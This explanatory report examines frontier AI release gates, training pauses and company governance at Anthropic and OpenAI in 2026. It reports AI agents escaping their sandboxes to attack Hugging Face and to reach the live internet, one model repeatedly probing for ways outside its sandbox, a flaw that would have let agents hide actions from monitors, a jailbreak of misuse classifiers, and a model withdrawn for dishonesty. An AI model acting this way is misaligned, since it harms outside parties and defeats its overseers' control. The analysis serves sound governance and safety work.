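Anthropic objected that the technique unlocked no special capabilities. In its tests, every other model could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a minor jailbreak might let through only those requests. It considered the Amazon finding a jailbreak of this kind.

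In *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, took the government's worry more seriously. It pointed out that Anthropic considered the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so Fable 5 would also be a security risk if people could easily get round its safeguards. That is correct, but the Amazon finding is weak evidence that they could. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the jailbreak alone added almost no risk, though it was a good reason to look for more dangerous ones.

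The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, weakness in them does not explain well why the suspension lasted so long. The Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence once Anthropic had accepted several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and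 their safeguards.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A government that puts more weight on how easily others could copy a technique might still want to act. The draft doesn't yet settle who would decide.

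### Anthropic's November hold on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The company had found its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

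Amodei's statement doesn't name the models, but the hold most likely covers unreleased successors to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Those two had come out on 9 November, and Scripps News noted when it reported the hold that Anthropic had kept updating both lines in recent months. Because the hold concerns *general* release, Anthropic may still be free to give the successors to vetted users.

It is unclear whether the pause began before or after 9 November. If it began before, Anthropic must have made an exception for Fable 5.2 or judged its classifiers good enough for that model. If it began after, the company found its classifiers inadequate for new models within three weeks of a major public release. Either way, Fable 5.2 presumably relies on much the same classifiers, and relying on them is reasonable only if the next models are considerably more dangerous.

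Johnson describes a six-week release delay, with a possible extension in January. Scripps News instead says the six weeks apply to Anthropic's postponed training of its next model. According to the statement Johnson quotes, the release is on hold until Anthropic can improve the classifiers. That condition is vague because the statement does not specify a required detection rate or who will check the result.

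The company had gone public 11 days before the announcement. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it was also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that practices like these spread to other companies because job candidates and customers reward the company that adopts them first. A hold could spread this way if rivals can see and copy its terms, but that is harder when the standard is unpublished.

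### What a head start gives defenders

The best argument for restricted access is that defenders can repair software before attackers get an equally good tool. By early June, Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release the models without safeguards.

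Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them. Suppose the model finds 300 flaws a week in a company's software, and the company's engineers can fix 100. After eight weeks the company has a list of 1,600 unfixed flaws, and anyone who steals the list can use it to attack the software. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. A developer deciding when to widen access should therefore count the repairs that users have installed, as well as the flaws its partners have found.

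A head start also reaches few of the people who need it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the 200 organisations in Glasswing were one in a thousand. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that access for 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", whereas a public release lets all defenders examine their own systems. But many of the 200 maintain software that others use, so a repair by one of them can protect millions of people without access to the model.

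Another argument for restricted access is that it produces evidence from real use. Partners can discover that a model damages files, misreports its work or blocks sensible requests, and the developer can correct these faults before releasing the model to millions of people. But vetted defenders don't use a model as criminals would. Developers can learn from them how often a filter would interrupt honest work, but not whether it would withstand someone determined to defeat it. Anthropic recognised a similar problem with Mythos Preview's protections against biological and chemical weapons. So few people had access to the model that the company planned to base its bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find weaknesses) and its monitoring of real threats on its public models.

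### Who gets the advantage, and who pays for it

Restricted access lets a private company decide who gets a powerful tool first. Anthropic's criteria for Glasswing are sensible, but a small hospital supplier outside the programme had no say in them, and it might face attackers with a comparable model before it got one to defend itself. The launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, which already had large security teams.

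The chosen users may not all have been limited to defensive work. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. The June suspension also gave the government a say in who got access. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, but partners in other countries were still waiting when the controls ended four days later.

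A company can also restrict access for business reasons. Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard that made the model less useful to people who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic said it was worried about accelerating AI development, while critics suspected it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Either motive would produce the same restriction, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the safeguard alone. After a backlash, the company agreed to make the restriction visible, which at least lets outsiders object to it.

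A developer that earns well from a restricted model has less reason to finish the work needed to release it to everyone. Restricted access can then become a premium product, and the review that was supposed to come before general release may never be completed. Anthropic gave Glasswing's members up to $100 million in usage credits, but it listed the restricted model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice what it later charged for Fable 5.

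There is little sign that this happened with Mythos Preview. The free credits covered much early use, Fable 5 followed after nine weeks, and a public launch offers a far larger market than 200 organisations. The stronger pressure was probably to open the model too soon. Still, Mythos Preview never had to pass a final review, because a successor replaced it. A developer could avoid both problems by publishing a deadline for reporting on the safeguards and stating which results would widen access or end it.

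### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user in one evening because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and pass it on.

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and three days later a researcher shows that the model can plan an attack on a power grid. By then 5,000 people have downloaded the weights. The developer can take them down and ask everyone to delete their copies, but if only ten people refuse, those ten can still use the model, and any of them can put the weights back online.

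The safeguards are just as hard to keep in place. Filters that run on the developer's servers aren't included with the weights, and users can turn off any filter that is. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't see what users ask the model, ban an abusive account or force anyone to install a safer version.

Before deciding to publish a model's weights, a developer has to test the version that a capable attacker could make from them by training away the refusals and attaching better tools. The developer also needs a larger margin for error, because someone may find a way to bring out a new ability a year after release. It can reduce the uncertainty by first offering the model through its own servers, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring.

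Open weights have advantages, some of which come from the same loss of control. Independent researchers can study the model without asking permission, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Users also keep access if a government orders the developer to switch the model off, whereas such an order cut off Fable 5's users around the world in June. These benefits may well outweigh the risk for most models, but the developer should be much more certain of that before publishing a model that can break into well-defended systems, because it can't restrict access afterwards if it was wrong.

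## Checks before training and internal use

Safety checks at public release come too late if a developer loses control of a model before any customer has used it, which can happen even when the weights are kept private. By the time a model is considered for release, it has already practised tasks on the company's computers, testers have pushed it to attempt attacks, and staff may have used it for months.

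Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, gives it to its engineers in April, runs its release tests in June and plans to launch in July. The June tests show that the model sometimes plants hidden flaws in code. The company can cancel the launch, but the model has already been writing the company's code for two months, perhaps including the code that runs the tests.

### What can go wrong before release

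Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist, whether or not the company ever plans to release the model.

A model can also take harmful actions while it is still in training. In pretraining, the first phase, it learns to predict text and doesn't act on anything. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer gives it tasks and rewards it for completing them. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other software, so this is usually when a badly behaved model can first damage something.

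Staff then use the model internally, including to help build the next one. If that speeds up research, a company could withhold every model from the public and still advance quickly towards more dangerous ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore defines pacing by when developers build AI above a given level of capability, rather than when they release it.

A strict release gate can even keep a model inside the company for longer. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If staff were using the model during those four months, the hold did not protect Anthropic's own systems.

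Well before 2026, researchers proposed checks at stages earlier than release. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that a developer pause certain research and development if its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it, as well as to deploy.

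METR found that company frameworks typically call for some testing during training. They cover internal use less consistently. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The unreleased model involved reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The harm therefore occurred during testing, to a company that had no part in the test.

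A release gate could not have prevented this incident, because the model had not reached the stage where one applies. A stricter gate might have made an incident more likely, because it would require more tests of hacking ability, with better tools and more attempts. These tests supply much of the evidence for a release decision.

Requiring monitoring during the test itself could have helped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that before the incident the company concentrated its monitoring on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If that rule had been in place in July, staff might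 have stopped the attack sooner, but they might not have prevented it altogether, since a monitor can raise an alert only after it detects suspicious activity.

OpenAI temporarily withdrew a model for long-running tasks from its own staff. The model often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though some of that activity may have involved models it had already released.

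### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately for each kind of work whether that work could safely resume.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. A significant amount of the work with Astra remained on hold until it met the stricter security rules. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment".

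An engineer can check the security condition by going through a list of controls. The alignment condition is much looser, because OpenAI didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Much research continued during the pause. OpenAI said in September that some work had resumed under stricter controls. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Its own teams judged whether each condition was met, and outside organisations were to be involved later. The Insider, a Russian outlet citing the Guardian, reported that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

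### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got onto the live internet, which it was not supposed to be able to reach. Its task was to find information about a person using stored web pages. When its searches failed, it sent a public chatbot 18 requests for help. OpenAI's automatic shutdown did not work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert had top priority, staff took five times as long as the rules allowed.

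OpenAI already had a safety case for this run, based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second was more accurate, since an alert did reach staff. Because OpenAI had written the assumptions down, it could see at once that the argument for continuing had failed.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for others. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

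OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days evidently run from the day of the incident, but OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of the affected work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

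Requiring another attack on the system mattered more than requiring a repair. OpenAI's test agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. A company that had only fixed the original gap would have restarted training with those flaws in place. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, though a route that is harder to exploit could still exist. Training now runs without live internet access.

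OpenAI decided for itself that it had met the conditions. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

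### Safety cases before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September while the pause was still in force, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

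The documentation would explain how the developer has trained the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the run. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. 卜 reports these details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* and adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, the developer should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. Internal oversight bodies would be able to read the case, and auditors would get enough access to check its claims.

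This is much closer to a complete gate than the August pause was. It specifies the stage, the judges and what happens when the argument fails, but not how strong the argument has to be. OpenAI does recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested and setting levels that would block the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines don't cover pretraining or internal or external deployment. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable if the worry is what a model does with tools, but it means the guidelines don't address theft of the pretrained weights.

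In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi, the critic who publishes as thezvi, thought that full adoption would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice, though still short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Zvi also wanted developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is sensible because an agent that tries to reach the internet and fails reveals a fault in its training, and the next agent may succeed.

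Sean Heelan, whom Zvi quotes, objected that OpenAI seemed to assume the training had to happen and that its task was to minimize incidents. He would let a company train this way only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and he considers any difficulty in guaranteeing that the company's problem. Zvi would tolerate some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not unlimited damage. Zvi's version is more workable, since no company can guarantee that a complex system will never fail. But somebody would have to estimate the worst plausible damage before each run, and victims would need a way to collect compensation.

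By 18 November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases.

### Anthropic's later pretraining run

Anthropic delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, mainly to protect model weights better and to improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If the concern is theft, this is the right stage to delay, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. According to Tech Trenches, a stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and gave protection against theft as the reason.

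Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. It will make that judgement itself, and the announcement doesn't specify what progress would be enough. The original schedule isn't public, so outsiders can't check the delay against it. The delay covers only the new run, so Anthropic could continue to use and sell its existing models.

Anthropic says the extra time has already been useful. Staff it moved to security and monitoring found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since 18,000 outdated software packages might matter less than one exposed password. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial concession because leading American companies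 are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reports.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new rule is a 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days.

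A two-week wait delays research by less than two weeks, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 30% faster, they could do 14 days' work in 10.8 days, so the wait would set them back by about three days. A 90-day wait would set them back by about 21 days. If the new model would make them ten times faster, the 14-day wait would set them back by nearly 13 days. The rule therefore delays research more when a new model is a bigger improvement, which is when Amodei's worry is most serious, but never by more than two weeks per model.

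As announced, the delay does not depend on test results. Anthropic could change that by testing the model for sabotage during the delay and extending it if the results were bad. Even a fixed delay has some value, because it gives testers time to find a serious fault before the model begins to influence its successor.

Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, as Tech Trenches points out. Safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a researcher might use the new model to find errors in the tasks Anthropic uses to train its models. Fixing those errors makes a future model less likely to learn to cheat, and probably also makes it more capable. An evaluator inside the company could check such cases by reading the records of what staff asked the model to do.

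### Objections to earlier gates

A developer can't test a model before training it, but it can test the safeguards around it. Before a run starts, it can check that alerts reach someone, try the off switch, and have its strongest existing model attack the sandbox. The shutdown that failed in September had the kind of fault that a drill might have found without the new model.

The developer can then train in steps and continue only if each checkpoint passes its tests. OpenAI's smaller runs in August served a similar purpose. Training in steps doesn't remove the risk, because a stronger model may find an escape route that older models missed. OpenAI's guidelines recommend a safety analysis, followed by using checkpoints from the frontier run itself to attack the sandbox. The developer therefore has to accept some of the danger to measure the rest.

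Delays also hold up safety research, much of which needs the most capable models. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation as well as training, so it presumably stopped some tests that would have helped the company understand its models. Exempting safety work, as Anthropic does, makes sense when the danger is that AI research will move too fast, but not when the danger is that a model will escape, because a model with tools can do as much damage in a safety experiment as in any other. OpenAI's approach of first moving safety work into secure environments is better suited to the risk of escape.

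Internal use is also hard to define. OpenAI counts sandboxed work as research and employees' practical work as internal deployment. But an engineer might ask a sandboxed model to repair training code and then copy the repair into the company's main systems. The company would then be using the model's work outside the sandbox, even though the model itself stayed inside. Anthropic says it has delayed the "full" internal deployment of a frontier model, which leaves unclear how many of its staff may use the model in the meantime.

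A rule based on access avoids some of these problems. The developer would apply stricter conditions as the model gains access to more, such as passwords, the internet or code that will run elsewhere. OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra already works partly this way, since it applies whenever the model uses tools, whatever the purpose. Covering the engineer's copied repair would require a further rule, such as having a person or a separate system review any code from an unapproved model before it runs outside the sandbox.

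## Who decides inside the company

When a developer announces that "the company" has decided to release a model, one executive may have made the decision, or several bodies may have acted in turn. Producing the evidence, recommending what to do, deciding, and overruling the decision are four separate powers.

Suppose a test team finds that a new model completes 12 of 40 attacks on protected networks. An internal safety group reads the results and recommends another month of work on the filters. The chief executive sets the launch for Monday anyway, which the company's rules allow. The board could stop the launch but doesn't meet until Thursday, so the model is released against the only safety advice anyone gave.

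A board that can overrule the chief executive has little real power if it learns only what the chief executive chooses to tell it. Advisers are also less likely to recommend a delay if the person whose plans it would hold up can remove them.

### From test team to chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework describes how the company reviews a model before release. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The group can first ask for slower investigations or an outside expert's opinion. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report covers the safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or explains what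 would make the safeguards sufficient.

The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and can accept the remaining risk against the group's advice. He can also decide without consulting the group, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which at least gives them a way to notice when a launch goes against that recommendation.

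OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. In April 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The company says that short terms bring in fresh perspectives. Leadership could also use them to drop a member who keeps recommending delays within a year, without having to give a reason. Leadership also controls the framework, since the group can only recommend changes to it.

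OpenAI's chief executive answers to the board of its public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints that board and can remove its members. The Foundation's own board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can overrule the company on safety.

### The committee's power to halt a release

The committee was much less independent at first. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

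The clearest account of the committee's powers comes from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require new safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee could therefore act on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose dishonesty crossed no capability threshold. On safety and security, the committee's members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

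The memorandum promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This is potentially stronger than the power in the Preparedness Framework, which lets the board reverse a decision that leadership has already made. A launch that needs the committee's approval can't go ahead while the committee is waiting for answers, whereas a power to reverse decisions stops a launch only if the committee uses it in time. OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right, so outsiders can't tell which launches need the committee's consent.

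Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays of models on two occasions, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, which notes that the public still doesn't know which models were involved or why. The testimony is good evidence that the committee isn't merely ceremonial, but an order that the company resisted would be a harder test of its power, and there is no public record of one.

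The committee's independence depends heavily on Kolter. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer but is not allowed to be one of its directors. In September 2026, every other member of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so his colleagues on the committee oversaw a business they also helped to run. The memorandum gives the committee the power to halt a release but includes no provision for the chair to use that power alone.

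The agreements required OpenAI to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set a deadline of one year after the restructuring, which fell in late October 2026. By September, OpenAI had not named this director. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

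The committee also depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show why this dependence matters. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

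The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have intervened, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told it about these events. Even a well-informed committee of part-time directors would have struggled to review a decision made in three days. It could instead have set a rule in advance, such as requiring all similar tests to stop after any escape until someone outside the test team approved a restart.

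On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company it controls as defendants, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims. A company spokesperson said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

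### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. They judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need the consent of either. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. He presumably owns a large stake in the company, as Amodei does, so requiring both to agree did little to reduce the conflict of interest.

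The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Their main power is to elect some of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive, but this is a slow way to stop a particular launch. The Trust could presumably hold up a release more directly by refusing to approve a risk report, but the 2026 policy requires its approval only when Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to its rivals.

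Anthropic's stock listing in November 2026 makes the Trust more important, because executives now also have to consider public investors who may sell if a launch slips. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. If that provision survived the listing, the Trust's independence depends partly on who owns the shares and how many votes those shares carry.

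Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a company body must accept the safety case before general release. That body answers to Google's management and ultimately to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of the shareholder votes, and no outside trust or nonprofit has authority over them. The people with the most power to overrule a release are therefore among those with the most money at stake.

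### The joint safety board with Microsoft

OpenAI once shared a safety board with Microsoft, its main investor. The board was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2024 that he had heard the joint board never approved the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*, OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

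Hagey also reports that Altman told directors that winter that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the records and found approval for only one.

A similar accusation came up in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the directors had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with them.

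*There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer put accusations of dishonesty to Altman, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them. Some of the witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Musk owns a competing company, Zilis works for another of his companies, and Murati now runs a rival start-up. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), which makes it harder to dismiss her account as a grudge. The jury rejected Musk's suit, but the case was about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether her account is correct.

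If these accounts are right, the joint board failed because others could go ahead without its approval, or report an approval it had never given. More formal power would not have fixed that. A more practical remedy would be to make the computer system that launches models require a signed approval from the safety board, with a copy sent to every director. An executive could still override the safety board, but doing so would leave a record.

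### The three dismissed safety researchers

The executives who decide on releases can dismiss the employees who produce the evidence. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about a week before they made their accounts public on 8 October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the attack from outside.

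Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns could be dismissed next.

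OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an internal investigation confirmed this. It also says that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it has not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sympathises with the researchers but accepts that legal and practical reasons may keep OpenAI from explaining itself fully.

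The public evidence doesn't establish which side is right. Confidentiality rules are legitimate because leaked model weights or security flaws could do serious damage, and the rules apply to safety staff too. But OpenAI has not published what the three disclosed, so nobody outside the company can judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

The researchers also wrote to the Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR among four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. Balesni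 and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. The announcement is good evidence that it did not, though it doesn't give any evidence about why OpenAI dismissed them.

Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage useful disclosures. An engineer who sees a model evade its monitor may wonder whether she will be fired for describing the problem to an outside evaluator. If the rules are vague, her safest choice is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this effect by listing what staff may share, giving written reasons for any dismissal, and letting the Foundation's committee examine the evidence when the dismissed employee worked on safety.

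The dispute also fits a longer history of dissent at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, left in 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he argued the company's habit of releasing models and learning from the problems guarantees periodic failures. Leike and Robinson both saw the company's safety work from the inside and made similar complaints more than two years apart, though people who leave in protest aren't a random sample of staff.

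### Why executives decide, and what it costs

Companies have good reasons to leave release decisions to executives. Executives can see the test results, security reports and plans for the next model together, while a director may see only a summary. They can also act quickly. A chief executive can cancel a launch on the afternoon a serious fault appears, and a committee may need days to meet. If one named person decides, everyone also knows whom to blame when a release goes wrong, whereas several bodies that each approved part of it could blame one another.

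But executives also gain from releasing the model, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose one more month of testing would cost a company $200 million in revenue and halve a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The extra month would prevent $250 million of damage on average, so it is worth the cost. But if the company would have to pay for only $2 billion of the damage, the month would save it only $10 million on average. An executive who cares only about the company's finances would release the model now.

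Real executives care about more than this, and an accident could ruin their company's reputation. Companies do sometimes give up a launch, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But financial pressure can affect how even honest executives read ambiguous evidence. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that the companies' own governance structures would not be enough to change this (CNBC, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

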